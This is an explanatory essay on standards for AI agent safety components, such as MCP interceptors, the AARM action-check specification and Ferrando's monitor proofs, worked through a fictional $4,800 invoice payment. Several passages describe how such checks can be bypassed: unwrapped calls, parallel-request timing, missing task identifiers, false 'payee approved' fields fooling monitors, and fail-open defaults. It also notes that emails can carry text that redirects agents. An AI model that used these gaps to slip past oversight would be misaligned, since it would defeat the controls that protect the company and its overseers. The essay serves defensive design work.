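# Open Standards and Proprietary Implementations for AI Safety and Control Components

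## The parts of a safety component and the ways to disclose them

A safety component is software outside an AI model that checks the model's inputs, outputs or actions and can trigger a response, such as blocking a reply or holding an action until a person reviews it. These components matter most for agents, which are AI systems that can call other programs to send an email, change a database record or move money without a person typing the command. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) gives the usual argument for placing the check outside the model. An agent reads emails, web pages and documents from strangers, any of which may contain text written to redirect it, and nobody can inspect its reasoning well enough to be sure it hasn't been redirected. The dependable place to intervene is therefore the point where the agent's decision becomes an operation on another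 system.

Large companies usually run more than one agent. The consultancy BCG describes firms with dozens of software platforms and several agents on each, where managing every platform separately duplicates work. Forrester's *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* frames the problem as applying consistent policies to agents from many vendors, and adds that most existing control products are still tied to a single vendor's ecosystem. Such a company wants to write one set of checks and apply it everywhere. The firms that sell checks would like the business, but many of them do not want to publish their detectors, which are their product and what an attacker would most like to study. There are many such firms. The Agent Security Index, a small online directory, listed 102 tools in November 2026, 42 of them open source.

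For one set of checks to work across all agents, sellers have to publish some information about their products, though they may be able to keep some of it private. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) explains that unless one company supplies the whole system, the companies supplying its parts need to know who handles which function and what data passes between them. US officials have begun to encourage companies to agree on these matters (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). In *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards*, a 2026 opinion piece in Observer, an adviser to businesses complains that firms are already connecting agents to payment systems without an agreed view of proper oversight.

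### An invoice for $4,800

In this example, a clerk has asked an agent in a company's accounts department to pay the month's approved invoices. Among the emails, the agent finds a $4,800 bill from a supplier the company has never paid, and it calls the payment system. The company and its risk scores are fictional, but the mechanisms follow published designs.

The component first intercepts the call, before it reaches the payment system. This order matters because a bank transfer can be impossible to reverse, and an alarm after the transfer would only alert the company to its loss. The interface is the agreed point where a component attaches, together with the data it receives there.

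To judge the payment, the component needs an event, which is a structured description of the attempted action. Errico writes an action as

a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts)

where t is the tool, op the operation, p its parameters, id the identities involved, ctx the context that has built up during the session, and ts the time. For the invoice, t is the payment system and op is a transfer. The parameters p hold the amount and the supplier's account number, while id names the clerk, the service account whose credentials the agent uses, and the agent's session. So far this is a perfectly ordinary payment. If anything is wrong, it will probably show in ctx: say, that the agent itself created the supplier's record two minutes earlier, from the same email that contained the bill. Errico's own recurring example has this shape too. An agent may have permission to read customer data and permission to send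 email, and yet an email to an outside address straight after reading the data may be a leak.

The scoring model turns the event into an estimate of risk. It can be a set of hand-written rules, a trained classifier, or a second language model with instructions to assess the payment. One simple score in Errico's specification measures how far an action has drifted from what the user asked for:

d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))

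Here r₀ is the original request, aₙ is the current action, and "embed" converts each into a list of numbers so that similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine compares the directions of the two lists, so a perfect match gives a distance of 0. Errico's sample event, in which an agent told to summarise sales for the leadership tries to email customer data to an outside partner, has a distance of 0.72. A commercial scoring model would presumably use many more signals. Suppose the one in the accounts department rates the invoice at 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

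A component needs a cut-off, the score at which the verdict changes, to turn a score into a decision. The company has set two cut-offs. A person must approve at scores of 0.5 or above, and the component refuses at 0.9 or above. If the company raised the lower cut-off to 0.7, the same payment would go through without approval, even though the scoring model hadn't changed. Errico prescribes no universal cut-off for drift and leaves each deployment to calibrate its own. The customer may therefore own the cut-off even when the vendor owns the scoring model.

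The verdict is the decision that the component returns. Errico requires support for five verdicts: allow, deny, modify (proceed with changed parameters), defer (wait, because the context is missing or contradictory) and ask a person. At 0.62, the verdict on the invoice is to ask a person. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body best known for its work on login systems, uses nearly the same case to illustrate a draft standard for approvals. An agent attempts a supplier payment above a set amount. The authorization system indicates that the payment can be approved and what is still needed. The agent keeps a reference to the pending request, and a manager approves it through the company's normal process. Before any money moves, the system evaluates the policy again with the manager's approval as evidence, so the agent cannot treat the approval alone as permission.

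Enforcement means carrying out the verdict, in this case by holding the transfer until the manager answers. The program that enforces may come from a different company than the program that decides, which is one reason the two need a common language. Enforcement must also handle a missing verdict. If the check breaks down or times out, a component that fails closed blocks the payment, and one that fails open lets it through. Errico forbids failing open for deferred actions.

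The last part is a receipt, a signed record of the action, the verdict on it and the outcome. Errico's version also contains the context at the time of the decision, the rule that matched, the identity of any approver, and a signature that an outsider can check offline. The adviser in Observer argues for such records by citing Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995 after one trader concealed losses of about £827 million. The trader also ran the office that recorded his trades. By the same reasoning, no agent should be able to alter the only authoritative record of what it did.

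Errico's formal notation combines the scoring model and the cut-off in a single function that takes the action and its context and returns a verdict. Separating the two helps with questions of disclosure. The score is then s = f(a, C), where a is the action and C the accumulated context, and the verdict that the cut-offs yield is v = g(s). A company could know the format of a and C, every detail of g and the full list of verdicts, and still have no access to f, which is the subject of most of the dispute over secrecy. Not every component divides this cleanly. A flat prohibition, such as never paying an account on a fraud list, leads from event to verdict without a meaningful score, and a language model may answer "ask a person" directly without producing a number.

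### What "open" can mean

An open standard is a published specification that anyone may implement on stated terms, maintained by a body with a known procedure for changing it. ITU-T's *Definition of "Open Standards"*, which the telecommunications standards body endorsed in 2005, requires that the drafting process be reasonably open to all interested parties, that no single interest group dominate it, and that the text contain enough detail for competitors to build products that work together. Owners of patents essential to the standard may charge for licenses, as long as they license every applicant on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

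*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), edited for the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group, is a good example of a specification for a safety component. It defines the messages between a program that enforces access decisions and a program that makes them. The Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification* (2025) opened a 60-day public review, to be followed by a 14-day vote. Members approved the specification by 81 votes to one, with 25 abstentions, according to the Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026). Later revisions may add to the interface but must not change what is already there, so products built to version 1.0 should remain compatible.

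Errico calls AARM an open specification, and anyone can read it, but he is its only author and lists an industry consortium and a message protocol as future work. By ITU-T's test, AARM looks more like a proposal for an open standard than an open standard.

An ordinary software product is open source if anyone may use, study, modify and share its code. The code for a trained model does not reveal what the model learned, so version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) Open Source AI Definition requires more. Developers must share the model's parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Under the weaker condition of open weights, the developer releases the final parameters but withholds the training code and dataset. OSI points out that outsiders can run and adapt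 such a model but cannot reproduce it or trace the source of a fault.

Usage is looser than these definitions. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a moderation model that ROOST and OpenAI released together, as open source. The announcement offers a user guide and weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but does not mention training code or data. Judging by the announcement, it is an open-weights model.

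A proprietary implementation is a working product whose owner does not publish its code, weights or rules. Such a product can still implement an open standard, though the two are often treated as opposites. Gazitt and colleagues designed their interface so that the two programs can communicate "without requiring knowledge of each other's inner workings", and their specification does not cover the deciding program's policy language or architecture. PlainID, a vendor, puts its commercial decision engine behind this interface. In the invoice case, the company's payment gateway would send the engine the actor's identity, the requested action, the resource and the context, and would get back "true" or "false" with optional further information. The gateway would not need any information about how the engine reached its decision.

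The reverse combination also exists. Open Policy Agent is an open-source decision engine, but Curity's *OpenID Authorization Exchange (AuthZEN)* notes that an enforcement program written for it will not work with an engine built for XACML, an older access-control standard, because neither can process the other's requests. A company can therefore become tied to a product even when it can inspect the source code.

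Even a single part can be partly open. Gpt-oss-safeguard classifies content according to whatever written policy its user supplies. A payment company could adapt this idea by running a scoring model with public weights while keeping its instructions on what counts as a suspicious invoice private.

### Degrees of disclosure

Between a public document and a trade secret there are intermediate degrees, and different parts of one component can sit at different degrees.

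| Degree | Who has access | What it might cover in the invoice check |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, attackers included | The format of events and the list of possible verdicts |
| Shared with customers | Companies that run the component | Test results, and the reason for holding a payment |
| Shared in confidence | Auditors or other vendors under a duty of secrecy | Records of missed frauds, or supervised access to the scoring model |
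| Known only to the owner | The firm that built or configured the part | The weights and training data of the scoring model |

Buyers can use contracts to move material up this table. The adviser in Observer wants large companies to demand independent test results and access to evidence after an incident, and points to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents with compliance checked by independent auditors. Legislators can also require disclosure, though they may meet resistance. Yoo reports that xAI has sued over a California law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data, arguing, among other things, that the law forces it to give up trade secrets.

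A secret can belong to someone other than the vendor. For agents that run entirely on a vendor's servers, Errico proposes that the vendor supply the point of attachment while the customer runs the policy service and controls its rules. The company in the example could then keep its cut-offs secret from the agent's maker. Some degrees of disclosure are also harder to reverse than others. An owner can publish a private scoring model later, but ROOST describes its release, approvingly, as one that nobody can ever withdraw.

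Three positions on what to disclose recur in this debate. The first is to publish everything, including scoring models, because outsiders can find and repair faults only in what they can examine. This is close to ROOST's view that "closed systems concentrate risk". The second is to publish the specifications (interfaces, messages and thresholds) but keep scoring models private. Buyers could then combine, compare and replace components, while vendors would keep their product and attackers would get no copy of the detector. The third is to publish as little as possible, because any description of a defence may help attackers get past it. Yoo warns that disclosing protections can give bad actors a roadmap, but he does not draw that conclusion, and he calls the same information critical for the companies that build on a model.

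## Interfaces that say where a check attaches and what it sees

Suppose a company runs agents on 6 platforms and wants to be free to use any of 10 checking products. If each platform has its own way of handing over a pending action and each product has its own way of receiving one, every pairing needs an adapter, code that translates between the two, for a total of 6 × 10 = 60 adapters. If they all supported the same interface, each platform and product would need only one connector to it, for a total of 6 + 10 = 16. Adding an eleventh product would then require one new connector instead of six new adapters.

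The saving depends on how many platforms there are and whether their interface versions match. With one platform and 10 products, the common interface takes 11 connectors, while separate adapters would take 10. If the six platforms split between two incompatible versions of the interface, every product needs two connectors to reach them all, and the total rises to 6 + 20 = 26.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to tools and data, has this problem. It has no standard way to add checks between an agent and its tools, so companies have built their own. The abstract of a talk at MCP Dev Summit North America (2026) describes this as the old problem of multiplying adapters, now at a new layer. Engineers at Bloomberg, the financial data company, lead much of the work on a remedy. Bloomberg (2026) lists separate mechanisms from Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI that already serve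 this purpose.

### Interceptors for the Model Context Protocol

The proposed remedy is the interceptor, a program that MCP software can discover and call at agreed points to check or change a message. Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter*, which set up a working group in April 2026, divides interceptors into validators, which pass or fail a message, and mutators, which change it, for instance by removing personal data. Either can run inside the agent's program, beside it as a separate process, or on a remote server. In the example of the $4,800 invoice, a validator on the vendor's server could use the vendor's scoring model, and the agent platform would only need a way to call the validator.

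*Updated SEP* (Degiorgio, 2026) revises the proposal and works out many of its details. Each interceptor declares a hook, which names the events it receives and the phase (request, response or both). The fraud check would register for tool calls in the request phase, because the money would have moved by the response phase. The caller can set a time limit on each check, and an interceptor that crashes or times out fails closed by default. Degiorgio's pull request (a request to merge his changes into the shared text) closed without a merge. However, MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), a design note for a product that filters MCP traffic, describes the same main features in the proposal's successor.

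Several interceptors can act on one message, so their order matters. Validators run in parallel, since none of them alters the message. Mutators run one after another by priority number, because each works on the previous one's output. MCP Hangar also specifies the order at a trust boundary, where a message passes between software that a company trusts and software that it doesn't. Outgoing messages are mutated, validated, then sent, while incoming messages are validated, mutated, then processed. The outgoing order lets validators inspect exactly what will be sent, but it also means a mutator can remove information that a validator needs. For example, if a privacy tool replaces the supplier's account details with a code that only the payment system can decode, the fraud check that runs afterwards has to judge the payment without knowing who will receive it.

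An interceptor can also run in audit mode. A validator then records what it would have blocked but lets everything through, and a mutator works out its change without applying it. The original proposal had a third type, the observer, for recording. Peder Holdgaard Pedersen of Saxo Bank, one of the group's leads, wanted to keep it because he found it strange to have a validator whose result doesn't count. Degiorgio replied that audit mode lets a company install a check, study what it would have blocked, and then switch it to enforcement by changing one field. The charter has two types plus audit mode, so Degiorgio's design has prevailed so far.

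Audit mode suits private scoring models particularly well because a company can count a model's false alarms on the company's own payments before letting the model block any.

Two of Degiorgio's deletions narrow what the standard would guarantee. He removed the detailed message formats for each event, and he moved the execution of interceptor chains out of the protocol and into software development kits. The first deletion does little harm for tool calls, since MCP itself defines the message and a fraud check can still find the tool's name and arguments. But for exchanges with a language model, two platforms could send different structures under the same event name.

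Model Context Protocol's charter also puts the internals of the host, the application that runs the agent, out of scope. Its example of such internals is the engine that runs hooks inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The group will standardise the exchange between host and interceptor, while the host's maker decides how its program reaches that exchange. This should be acceptable to makers who want to keep their hosts private. The drawback is that a platform could support interceptors correctly and still let an agent reach the bank without calling one.

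Interceptors are a prototype with working code, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has not adopted them. Accounts of the proposal's status conflict. It began in November 2025 as SEP-1763 (short for Specification Enhancement Proposal). In July 2026 WorkOS, a software vendor, described it as an open issue still marked Draft, and the charter also listed it as a draft that month. According to MCP Hangar, though, the issue closed on 22 April and pull request 2624 replaced it. MCP Hangar is probably right, since the charter dates from the day before the closure and its list of work items hadn't changed by July. Neither number appears among the accepted and final proposals in MCP's index from late October. In late November, MCP's *MCP Extensions* still gave interceptors as its example of experimental work. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) sets out five priority areas for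 the protocol, none of them devoted to interceptors.

The experimental label matters to a buyer because maintainers may change anything in an experimental extension at any time, and two revisions need not be compatible, which is how 16 connectors turn into 26. Makers of software kits don't have to support extensions, and developers have to switch them on. The Go version, Model Context Protocol's *MCP Interceptors* (2026), came with its own copy of MCP's software kit so that its developers could add the methods interceptors need. When only one side supports an extension, Model Context Protocol's rules say that side can either fall back on the core protocol or reject the request. Falling back is harmless if the extension only improves how a menu looks, but if the extension is a fraud check, the invoice gets paid unchecked, so the company would have to make the extension mandatory.

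### Four places to attach a check

AARM, the specification for checking agents' actions, does not depend on MCP. Errico names four architectures for it, which he says have different trust properties: a gateway on the protocol, instrumentation in a software development kit, monitoring in the operating system's kernel, and integration by the agent's vendor. How each one affects the invoice depends on where it sits.

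| Place | What it could learn about the payment | How a payment could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway between agent and tools | The tool call, its parameters and earlier calls through the same gateway | The agent reaches the bank by another route |
| Software kit inside the agent's program | The call, the clerk's request and the emails the agent read | A developer forgets to wrap a call, or the agent's program is itself compromised |
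| Kernel of the machine | That a program connected to the bank, usually without the encrypted contents | It looks like any other connection to the same bank |
| Hook supplied by the agent's vendor | Whatever the vendor sends | The vendor calls the hook too late, or only for some actions |

Any of these can stop a payment if it holds the action while the check runs, but some can distinguish between payments more precisely than others. A kernel monitor could cut the connection to the bank, but that would block the good invoices along with the bad one. The monitor is more useful with a gateway. If the kernel allows only the gateway to contact the bank, the agent can't reach the bank any other way, and the gateway can check the details of each payment.

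When an agent runs on its vendor's servers, the customer cannot alter the agent's program or watch the kernel, and a gateway covers only the calls that come back to the customer's own systems. For everything else, the customer depends on the vendor's hook. Errico's definition of AARM implies that the hook must fire before the action, that the check must have access to the session's earlier actions and the data the agent has read, and that the vendor's system must follow the check's decision.

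Errico writes that his requirements will let vendors build different products "while ensuring interoperability". That seems too strong for the current version, because the message protocol is still to come and two products could both meet his requirements but need an adapter to work together. AARM gives buyers a good list of things to ask for, but on its own it does not reduce the 60 adapters to 16.

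### How much a view can leave out

Attaching a check in the right place is no use if the check receives the wrong information. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, offers a theory of what it needs. His field is runtime verification, which compares a program's behaviour with a stated rule while the program runs. His system, AgenticRV, lets different kinds of monitor watch the same agent. Adapters translate activity in MCP, in LangGraph (a framework for building agents) and in Agent2Agent (a protocol for delegating tasks between agents) into a common event:

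e = ⟨ι, a, k, t, d⟩

Here ι identifies the event, a is the adapter that produced it, k is its kind, t is the time and d is the data. The format standardises the envelope and lets d hold whatever the source exposes.

Each monitor then gets its own view of the event. A projection π selects the fields that the monitor may receive, and an abstraction α turns them into the kind of input it understands, so that

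obs(e) = α(π(e))

Either step can also discard the event. A fraud model might receive the amount, the payee and the supplier's history, while a monitor that only checks for a manager's approval might receive two yes-or-no values.

To say how much a view can safely leave out, Ferrando starts from the question that the monitor has to settle. Let b(τ) be the correct answer after a history of events τ, for example whether the pending payment goes to an approved payee. The view is sufficient if, for any two histories τ and τ′ that could occur,

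obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

Ferrando proves that a monitor can always give the exact answer from its view if and only if any two histories that look the same to it have the same right answer. When this condition holds, the monitor can take any history that produces its view and give the answer for that history. Otherwise, some pair of histories looks identical but calls for different answers, and the monitor must get one of them wrong.

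If the view of the invoice payment contains the amount, the time and the clerk's name but omits the payee, a $4,800 payment to a supplier the company has used for ten years looks the same as one to the stranger. No scoring model can tell the two payments apart using this view. It can only hold both or release both. Ferrando makes the same point with a report whose destination is missing, and adds that rejecting every ambiguous request may prevent harm but doesn't recover the lost distinction.

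The company could still withhold the account number from the vendor and instead send a field showing whether the payee is approved. That would be enough for the rule as long as the program that fills in the field is reliable. Leaving out whole events is risky because some rules count them. If a manager's approval expires after six steps and the view omits a few of those steps, an expired approval will appear to be still valid.

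The condition depends only on the view and the rule, not on the scoring model. If the vendor publishes the fields its product reads, a customer can therefore check whether the product receives enough information without seeing how it uses that information. This is an argument for publishing interfaces while keeping scoring models private. The check works best for precise rules, such as never paying an unapproved payee. A rule like "stop payments that look fraudulent" has no agreed answer for some histories, so nobody could prove that a view is sufficient for it. Even for a precise rule, a sufficient view shows only that a correct monitor is possible, and the vendor's model may still be poor.

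### When blocking prevents harm

Ferrando also proves that blocking keeps a system safe under four assumptions. Every effect must pass through a point where a check can hold it. Decisions and effects must happen one at a time, so that the check works from what has actually happened. A mandatory check must reject every unsafe action before it is released. A rejection or a failed check must stop the action. The proof goes step by step through the history of completed effects. An empty history is safe, a blocked action adds nothing to it, and a released action has passed the check, so the history remains safe.

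The first assumption fails whenever a developer leaves a call unwrapped. This happened harmlessly in Ferrando's demonstration, where the application contacted its language model over a plain web connection, so the LangGraph adapter produced no events for those calls. In the accounts department, the equivalent might be an old script with its own login to the bank. Delegation raises a similar problem. If the accounts agent hands the payment to another company's agent, the component can block the outgoing request, but after that it may receive progress reports and have no control over what the other agent does.

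An otherwise correct check can fail because of timing. For example, a company might limit payments to new suppliers to $5,000 a day and receive two invoices for $4,800 together. If the component checks both before either payment has gone through, each is within the limit, and the company pays $9,600. Ferrando's second assumption rules this out, but a system that handles requests in parallel has to do extra work to satisfy it. A verdict also can't prevent an action if it arrives after the action has happened. Buyers should not rely on the label "before" alone, because an MCP request can carry it even when the adapter only reports the request and doesn't hold it for a verdict.

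A check can also lack the context that connects one event to another. Approval for one invoice should not count as approval for a different one, so the check needs to see an identifier for the task. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that MCP dropped its protocol-level sessions in the July 2026 release to make servers easier to run at scale. A component that relied on those sessions to group events would now need an identifier from the application.

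Finally, a component has to distinguish attempts from effects. Suppose a monitor enters a permanent state of violation when the agent tries to pay the stranger. The record of the attempt is accurate, but a policy that blocks requests whenever the monitor is in that state would refuse the rest of the month's invoices. Ferrando recommends a gate that checks whether the current request is permissible given the actions that have taken effect, with a separate monitor to record the failed attempt.

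### What Ferrando tested

The main experiment tests two monitors on an agent that responds to computer incidents. One tracks the order of events and requires an approval from the last six steps and a backup point from the last three before the agent repairs a system. The other checks the destination and text of outgoing reports. Scripts drove the agent through seven sequences with 34 tool decisions, 6 of them unsafe. With no monitor, all 6 unsafe actions went ahead. Each monitor alone let 2 through, and together they stopped all 6 without blocking any of the 28 safe actions. One unsafe report carried a field that wrongly described it as free of secrets. The first monitor relied on that field and let the report through, while the second read the text and caught it. A false "payee approved" field would fool a fraud check that relied on it in the same way.

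In a further experiment, more directly relevant to MCP interceptors, the agent obtained approvals inside LangGraph and sent 6 unsafe reports and 2 safe ones through MCP. When the monitors received events from both sources, with identifiers linking each event to its incident, they made no mistakes. Without the identifiers, one unsafe report went out because approval for one incident counted as approval for another. When the approval monitor received only MCP events, it missed the approvals, and the system blocked both safe reports. A payment check that receives only MCP traffic would likewise block approved payments if managers approve invoices elsewhere. The interceptors charter allows for events outside MCP, and this result suggests the working group should treat them as essential.

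These experiments demonstrate a mechanism, and Ferrando presents them that way. He wrote the rules and constructed the unsafe actions, and no language model chose the actions in either experiment. He also ran four scenarios with a small language model, once each, but that is far too few runs to estimate how often the system would fail in use. He did not compare the system with existing guardrail products.

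His timings suggest that the interface itself adds little delay. A guarded tool call took about 0.3 milliseconds with no monitors and 1.2 milliseconds with eight. But those monitors returned results instantly and ran in the same process, so the timings exclude delay from the scoring model and the network, which would probably account for most of the delay in a commercial product.

The work of configuring the checks may matter more. To connect the monitor that tracks the order of events, Ferrando selected 17 fields and wrote 57 lines of code to translate them and another 76 to link the monitor to the system. The company that runs the agent also has to decide which evidence to trust and what to do when a check fails. The 16 connectors in the opening example save much of the translation between products, but each company still has to fit the checks to its own rules.

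### Wrappers as a substitute for a standard

Developers can avoid some of the same work without waiting for vendors to agree. Any-guardrail, an open-source library from Mozilla.ai, gives Python programmers a single way to call many guardrail models, which are classifiers or language models that check text. The library's maintainers write one adapter for each model, so an application can switch models with little change to its code. For 10 products and 6 applications, the count is again about 16.

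The wrapper defines how to call a check, but the developer still decides where to call it and what to do with the result. If the accounts agent's programmer calls the library after the transfer, or ignores the result, the library cannot stop the transfer. Vendors also have no obligation to stay compatible with the library, so when one changes its product, the maintainers have to notice and repair the adapter. With a negotiated standard, the two sides instead declare which version they support and can detect a mismatch.

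A wrapper may well be enough for a company that writes all its own agents in Python, and it is available now, while interceptors remain experimental. If a company uses six platforms and vendors host some of them, it can't insert a library into the programs running on the vendors' servers, so it needs those vendors to offer a hook that waits for the check's result.

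## Messages that carry verdicts, reasons and records

When the $4,800 payment reaches the check with the right information attached, the check has to reply. If the reply is just "suspicious", the payment gateway's programmer can't tell whether to block the transfer, hold it, or release it and make a note. The two sides have to agree on a list of verdicts, what to send when the check breaks down, how to express reasons, and what record to keep.

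### Five verdicts, and what happens when none arrives

Two verdicts in Errico's AARM specification hold the payment and are easy to confuse. The component should ask a person (Errico's term is STEP_UP) when it has the information it needs but the company wants a manager's judgment, and defer when it lacks that information. Errico makes deferral compulsory in three situations: a rule refers to context that the session hasn't supplied yet, two rules of equal priority conflict, or the product has a confidence score and it falls below the deployment's limit. If the supplier's payment history is still loading, the component should defer, and the payment may clear ten seconds later without taking up a manager's time. Avoiding such requests can help limit fatigue among approvers, which Errico lists as an unsolved problem.

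A "modify" verdict creates a new action that nobody has assessed. For example, a component might replace the account number in the payment with the one on file. Ferrando's proof that blocking keeps a system safe covers only allowing and blocking, and he notes that a substituted action needs its own check.

Errico requires a deferred action to be denied by default if the deferral times out. He only recommends this default for approvals, but he also requires the action to stay blocked until a decision arrives, which leaves few alternatives to denial. He is less consistent about component failures. His core requirements prohibit any fail-open mode that bypasses the policy, but his description of a component inside a software kit lists failing open as a configuration option, though he recommends against it. Buyers should ask vendors which version they follow.

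One deferral can hold up other actions. If the agent's next step is to email the supplier a confirmation of payment, that email has to wait too, but unrelated invoices should go ahead. Errico also requires a limit on the number of deferred actions in a session, beyond which the component denies new ones. Suppose the limit is 20 and the supplier database goes down. The component then denies the twenty-first invoice for a reason unrelated to fraud. If the reply contains only "deny", the company will count this as a fraud alarm, and its false-alarm figures will be wrong.

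Ferrando's vocabulary deals with failure more directly, with four verdicts: permit, reject, inconclusive and error. Each verdict describes what a monitor found, and the company's policy determines the reaction, so a company could hold a payment but allow a calendar entry after the same "inconclusive" verdict. Ferrando's list suits messages from each monitor to the program that decides, and Errico's suits messages from that program to the one that enforces the decision, so a company with several vendors needs both.

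It also needs a rule for when monitors disagree. Ferrando's software offers three: a single rejection is decisive, all monitors must agree, or the monitor with the highest priority decides. If a fraud check rejects the invoice and a contract check permits it, the first rule blocks the payment. Errico's rule for conflicts at equal priority would defer it. Vendors can leave this choice to the customer even if they agree on the whole vocabulary.

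### Replacing one monitor with another

The common vocabulary lets Ferrando state exactly when swapping monitors doesn't change what the system does. A function translates each monitor's native verdicts into the four common ones, and it can use cut-offs when the native verdict is a number. The monitor's response contains the native verdict, the common verdict and control data: whether the monitor answered in time, whether its participation is mandatory, its priority, and which reactions it may trigger.

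Let R be the responses to an event e, and let η(R) be the same responses without the native verdicts and diagnostics. If C is the set of reactions available at that point of attachment, Ferrando requires the policy P to have the form

P(e, R, C) = P̄(e, η(R), C)

where P̄ reads only the stripped responses. Replacing a monitor then leaves the selected reaction unchanged whenever η(R) stays the same. The proof is one line long: P̄ is deterministic and receives the same inputs, so it gives the same output.

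This is almost trivial mathematically, but it is useful to a company writing its own rules. A rule that holds a payment whenever Vendor A's diagnostics mention a recently created supplier may break when the accounts department moves to Vendor B, but a rule that depends only on the common verdict "reject" will keep working. Vendors can also keep their scoring models private, because the policy requires nothing from inside the model. Ferrando checked his software by changing the native verdict behind each of the four common verdicts while keeping the control data fixed. The policies chose the same reaction in all four pairs.

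The control data matter as much as the verdict. Suppose the company allows two seconds for a reply and the new vendor takes three. Even if the new vendor's verdicts are identical to the old vendor's, the requests now time out, so η(R) has changed and the guarantee no longer applies.

Ferrando's result assumes that two monitors give the same replies, so it doesn't show that they detect fraud equally well. A buyer would want to find out whether their replies do match. In a month with no fraudulent invoices, an excellent model might permit all of the company's payments, and so would a program that always returns "permit". The two are interchangeable for that month, as the result implies, but the company would discover the difference when the first fraudulent invoice arrived.

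### Two scores of 0.83

Suppose two vendors check the $4,800 invoice and both return a score of 0.83. Vendor A's score is a calibrated probability, so about 83% of the payments it scores near 0.83 turn out to be fraudulent. Vendor B's score is a rank, so 0.83 means the invoice looks more suspicious than 83% of payments. The company makes 10,000 payments a month, and about 20 of them are fraudulent.

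On Vendor B's scale, 1,700 payments a month rank above this one. Even if all 20 frauds were among them, only about 1.2% of them would be fraudulent, and this payment, which ranks lower, is presumably safer still. The same score therefore means "probably fraud" from one vendor and "very probably fine" from the other.

The company's existing cut-offs, 0.5 for asking a person and 0.9 for refusing, would be unworkable with Vendor B, because the company would refuse 1,000 payments a month and send another 4,000 to managers. They are reasonable with Vendor A, whose scores are calibrated. Calibrated scores add up to the expected number of frauds, here 20, so on average no more than 40 payments can score 0.5 or above (40 × 0.5 = 20).

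A standard verdict avoids the problem as long as each score is converted with a cut-off chosen for its own scale. If the company is willing to review about 40 payments a month, it could set the cut-off at 0.5 for Vendor A and 0.996 for Vendor B. For this invoice, Vendor A's verdict is then "ask a person" and Vendor B's is "allow". The raw scores made the vendors appear to agree, but the verdicts show that they disagree, so the company can apply its rule for disagreements.

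The verdict does lose information, such as how close the payment was to the cut-off, and somebody still has to choose the cut-off. A customer who wants to make that choice needs the score, together with a published account of what the scale means and which payments the vendor used to calibrate it. Suppose Vendor A calibrated its model on customers for whom 1% of payments are fraudulent, while the rate at this company is 0.2%. If fraudulent and honest payments otherwise look the same in both places, the company can correct the score by converting it to odds and adjusting for the lower rate:

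(0.83 / 0.17) × (0.002 / 0.998) / (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.97

Odds of 0.97 correspond to a probability of about 0.49, just below the cut-off of 0.5, so the invoice would go through without review. The original 0.83 was accurate for the vendor's other customers but much too high for this one.

Standardising the name of a score, or even its formula, may not make scores comparable between products. Errico's drift formula lets each product choose its own model for turning text into numbers. He also recommends tracking drift over a whole session but doesn't prescribe a method, giving a running maximum and a moving average as examples. If three actions have distances of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, the running maximum is 0.7, while a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest value is about 0.38. Two products could put these figures in the same field, but a cut-off that suited one would be wrong for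 the other.

### Card payments as a precedent

The card industry already combines a public message format with private scoring. EMVCo, which maintains technical specifications for payment cards, publishes EMV 3-D Secure, a specification for checking online purchases. The merchant sends the bank that issued the card information about the transaction, the payment method and the device. The bank uses this information to judge whether the buyer is the real cardholder.

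The specification defines the data that the two sides exchange, and issuers can use their own tools to assess the risk. EMVCo explains in a white paper that a standard set of device data helps with this assessment. SAS, a software company, shows its customers how to import the specification's data elements into its fraud product. Marqeta, a card-issuing platform, offers a decision service that follows the specification and determines whether a purchase needs stronger authentication. This is very close to the main proposal for AI safety components, in which a commercial product receives an event and returns a reply, both in a public format.

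The reply combines a one-letter status with a two-digit reason. *3DS response*, a guide from the payment gateway TxShield, lists statuses that include Y for successful authentication, N for failed authentication, C for a required challenge to the buyer, R for rejection by the issuer, and U when the check could not be performed. Shopify (2023) requires a reason code with N, U and R. The codes in CardinalCommerce's *Transaction Status Reason Values* include 11 for suspected fraud, 14 for a timeout at the issuer's authentication server and 22 for a technical fault there. The codes therefore distinguish a suspicious purchase from a broken check, which would have helped the company with the 20 deferred invoices.

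Codes 15 to 18 represent four bands of confidence, from low to very high. Bands are easier to compare across issuers than raw scores, but CardinalCommerce's list gives no percentages for them, so one issuer's "high" could still be another's "medium".

Systems that share a status may still respond to it differently. TxShield advises merchants to continue to payment on a U status, which amounts to failing open, whereas a deferred action under AARM ends in denial by default. Failing open is easier to defend for card payments because the purchase still has to pass authorisation, while an agent's bank transfer may have no later check.

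The card networks can define their own codes. IXOPAY's *Brand Specific Guidelines* lists codes that Mastercard defines, starting at 80, and Shopify's field accepts 01 to 26 and 80 to 99. A similar range would let safety vendors add reasons without waiting for a new version of a standard. Software that doesn't recognise a vendor's code could still act on the verdict.

The analogy with AI agents is weaker in several ways. 3-D Secure mainly checks whether the buyer is the cardholder, and an issuer in doubt can challenge the buyer to prove it. In the accounts department, everyone may agree on who the clerk is and which agent is acting. The worry is that an email has misled the agent, and a correct password would not help with that.

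Issuers also get better feedback than vendors of safety components. Cardholders report charges they didn't make, so a bank can compare its scores with later frauds and recalibrate. A safety vendor sees only what its customers send, and may never learn whether an action it stopped would have done harm. Card purchases are also similar enough for a specification to list the relevant data, whereas an agent's actions may range from deleting records to negotiating with a supplier.

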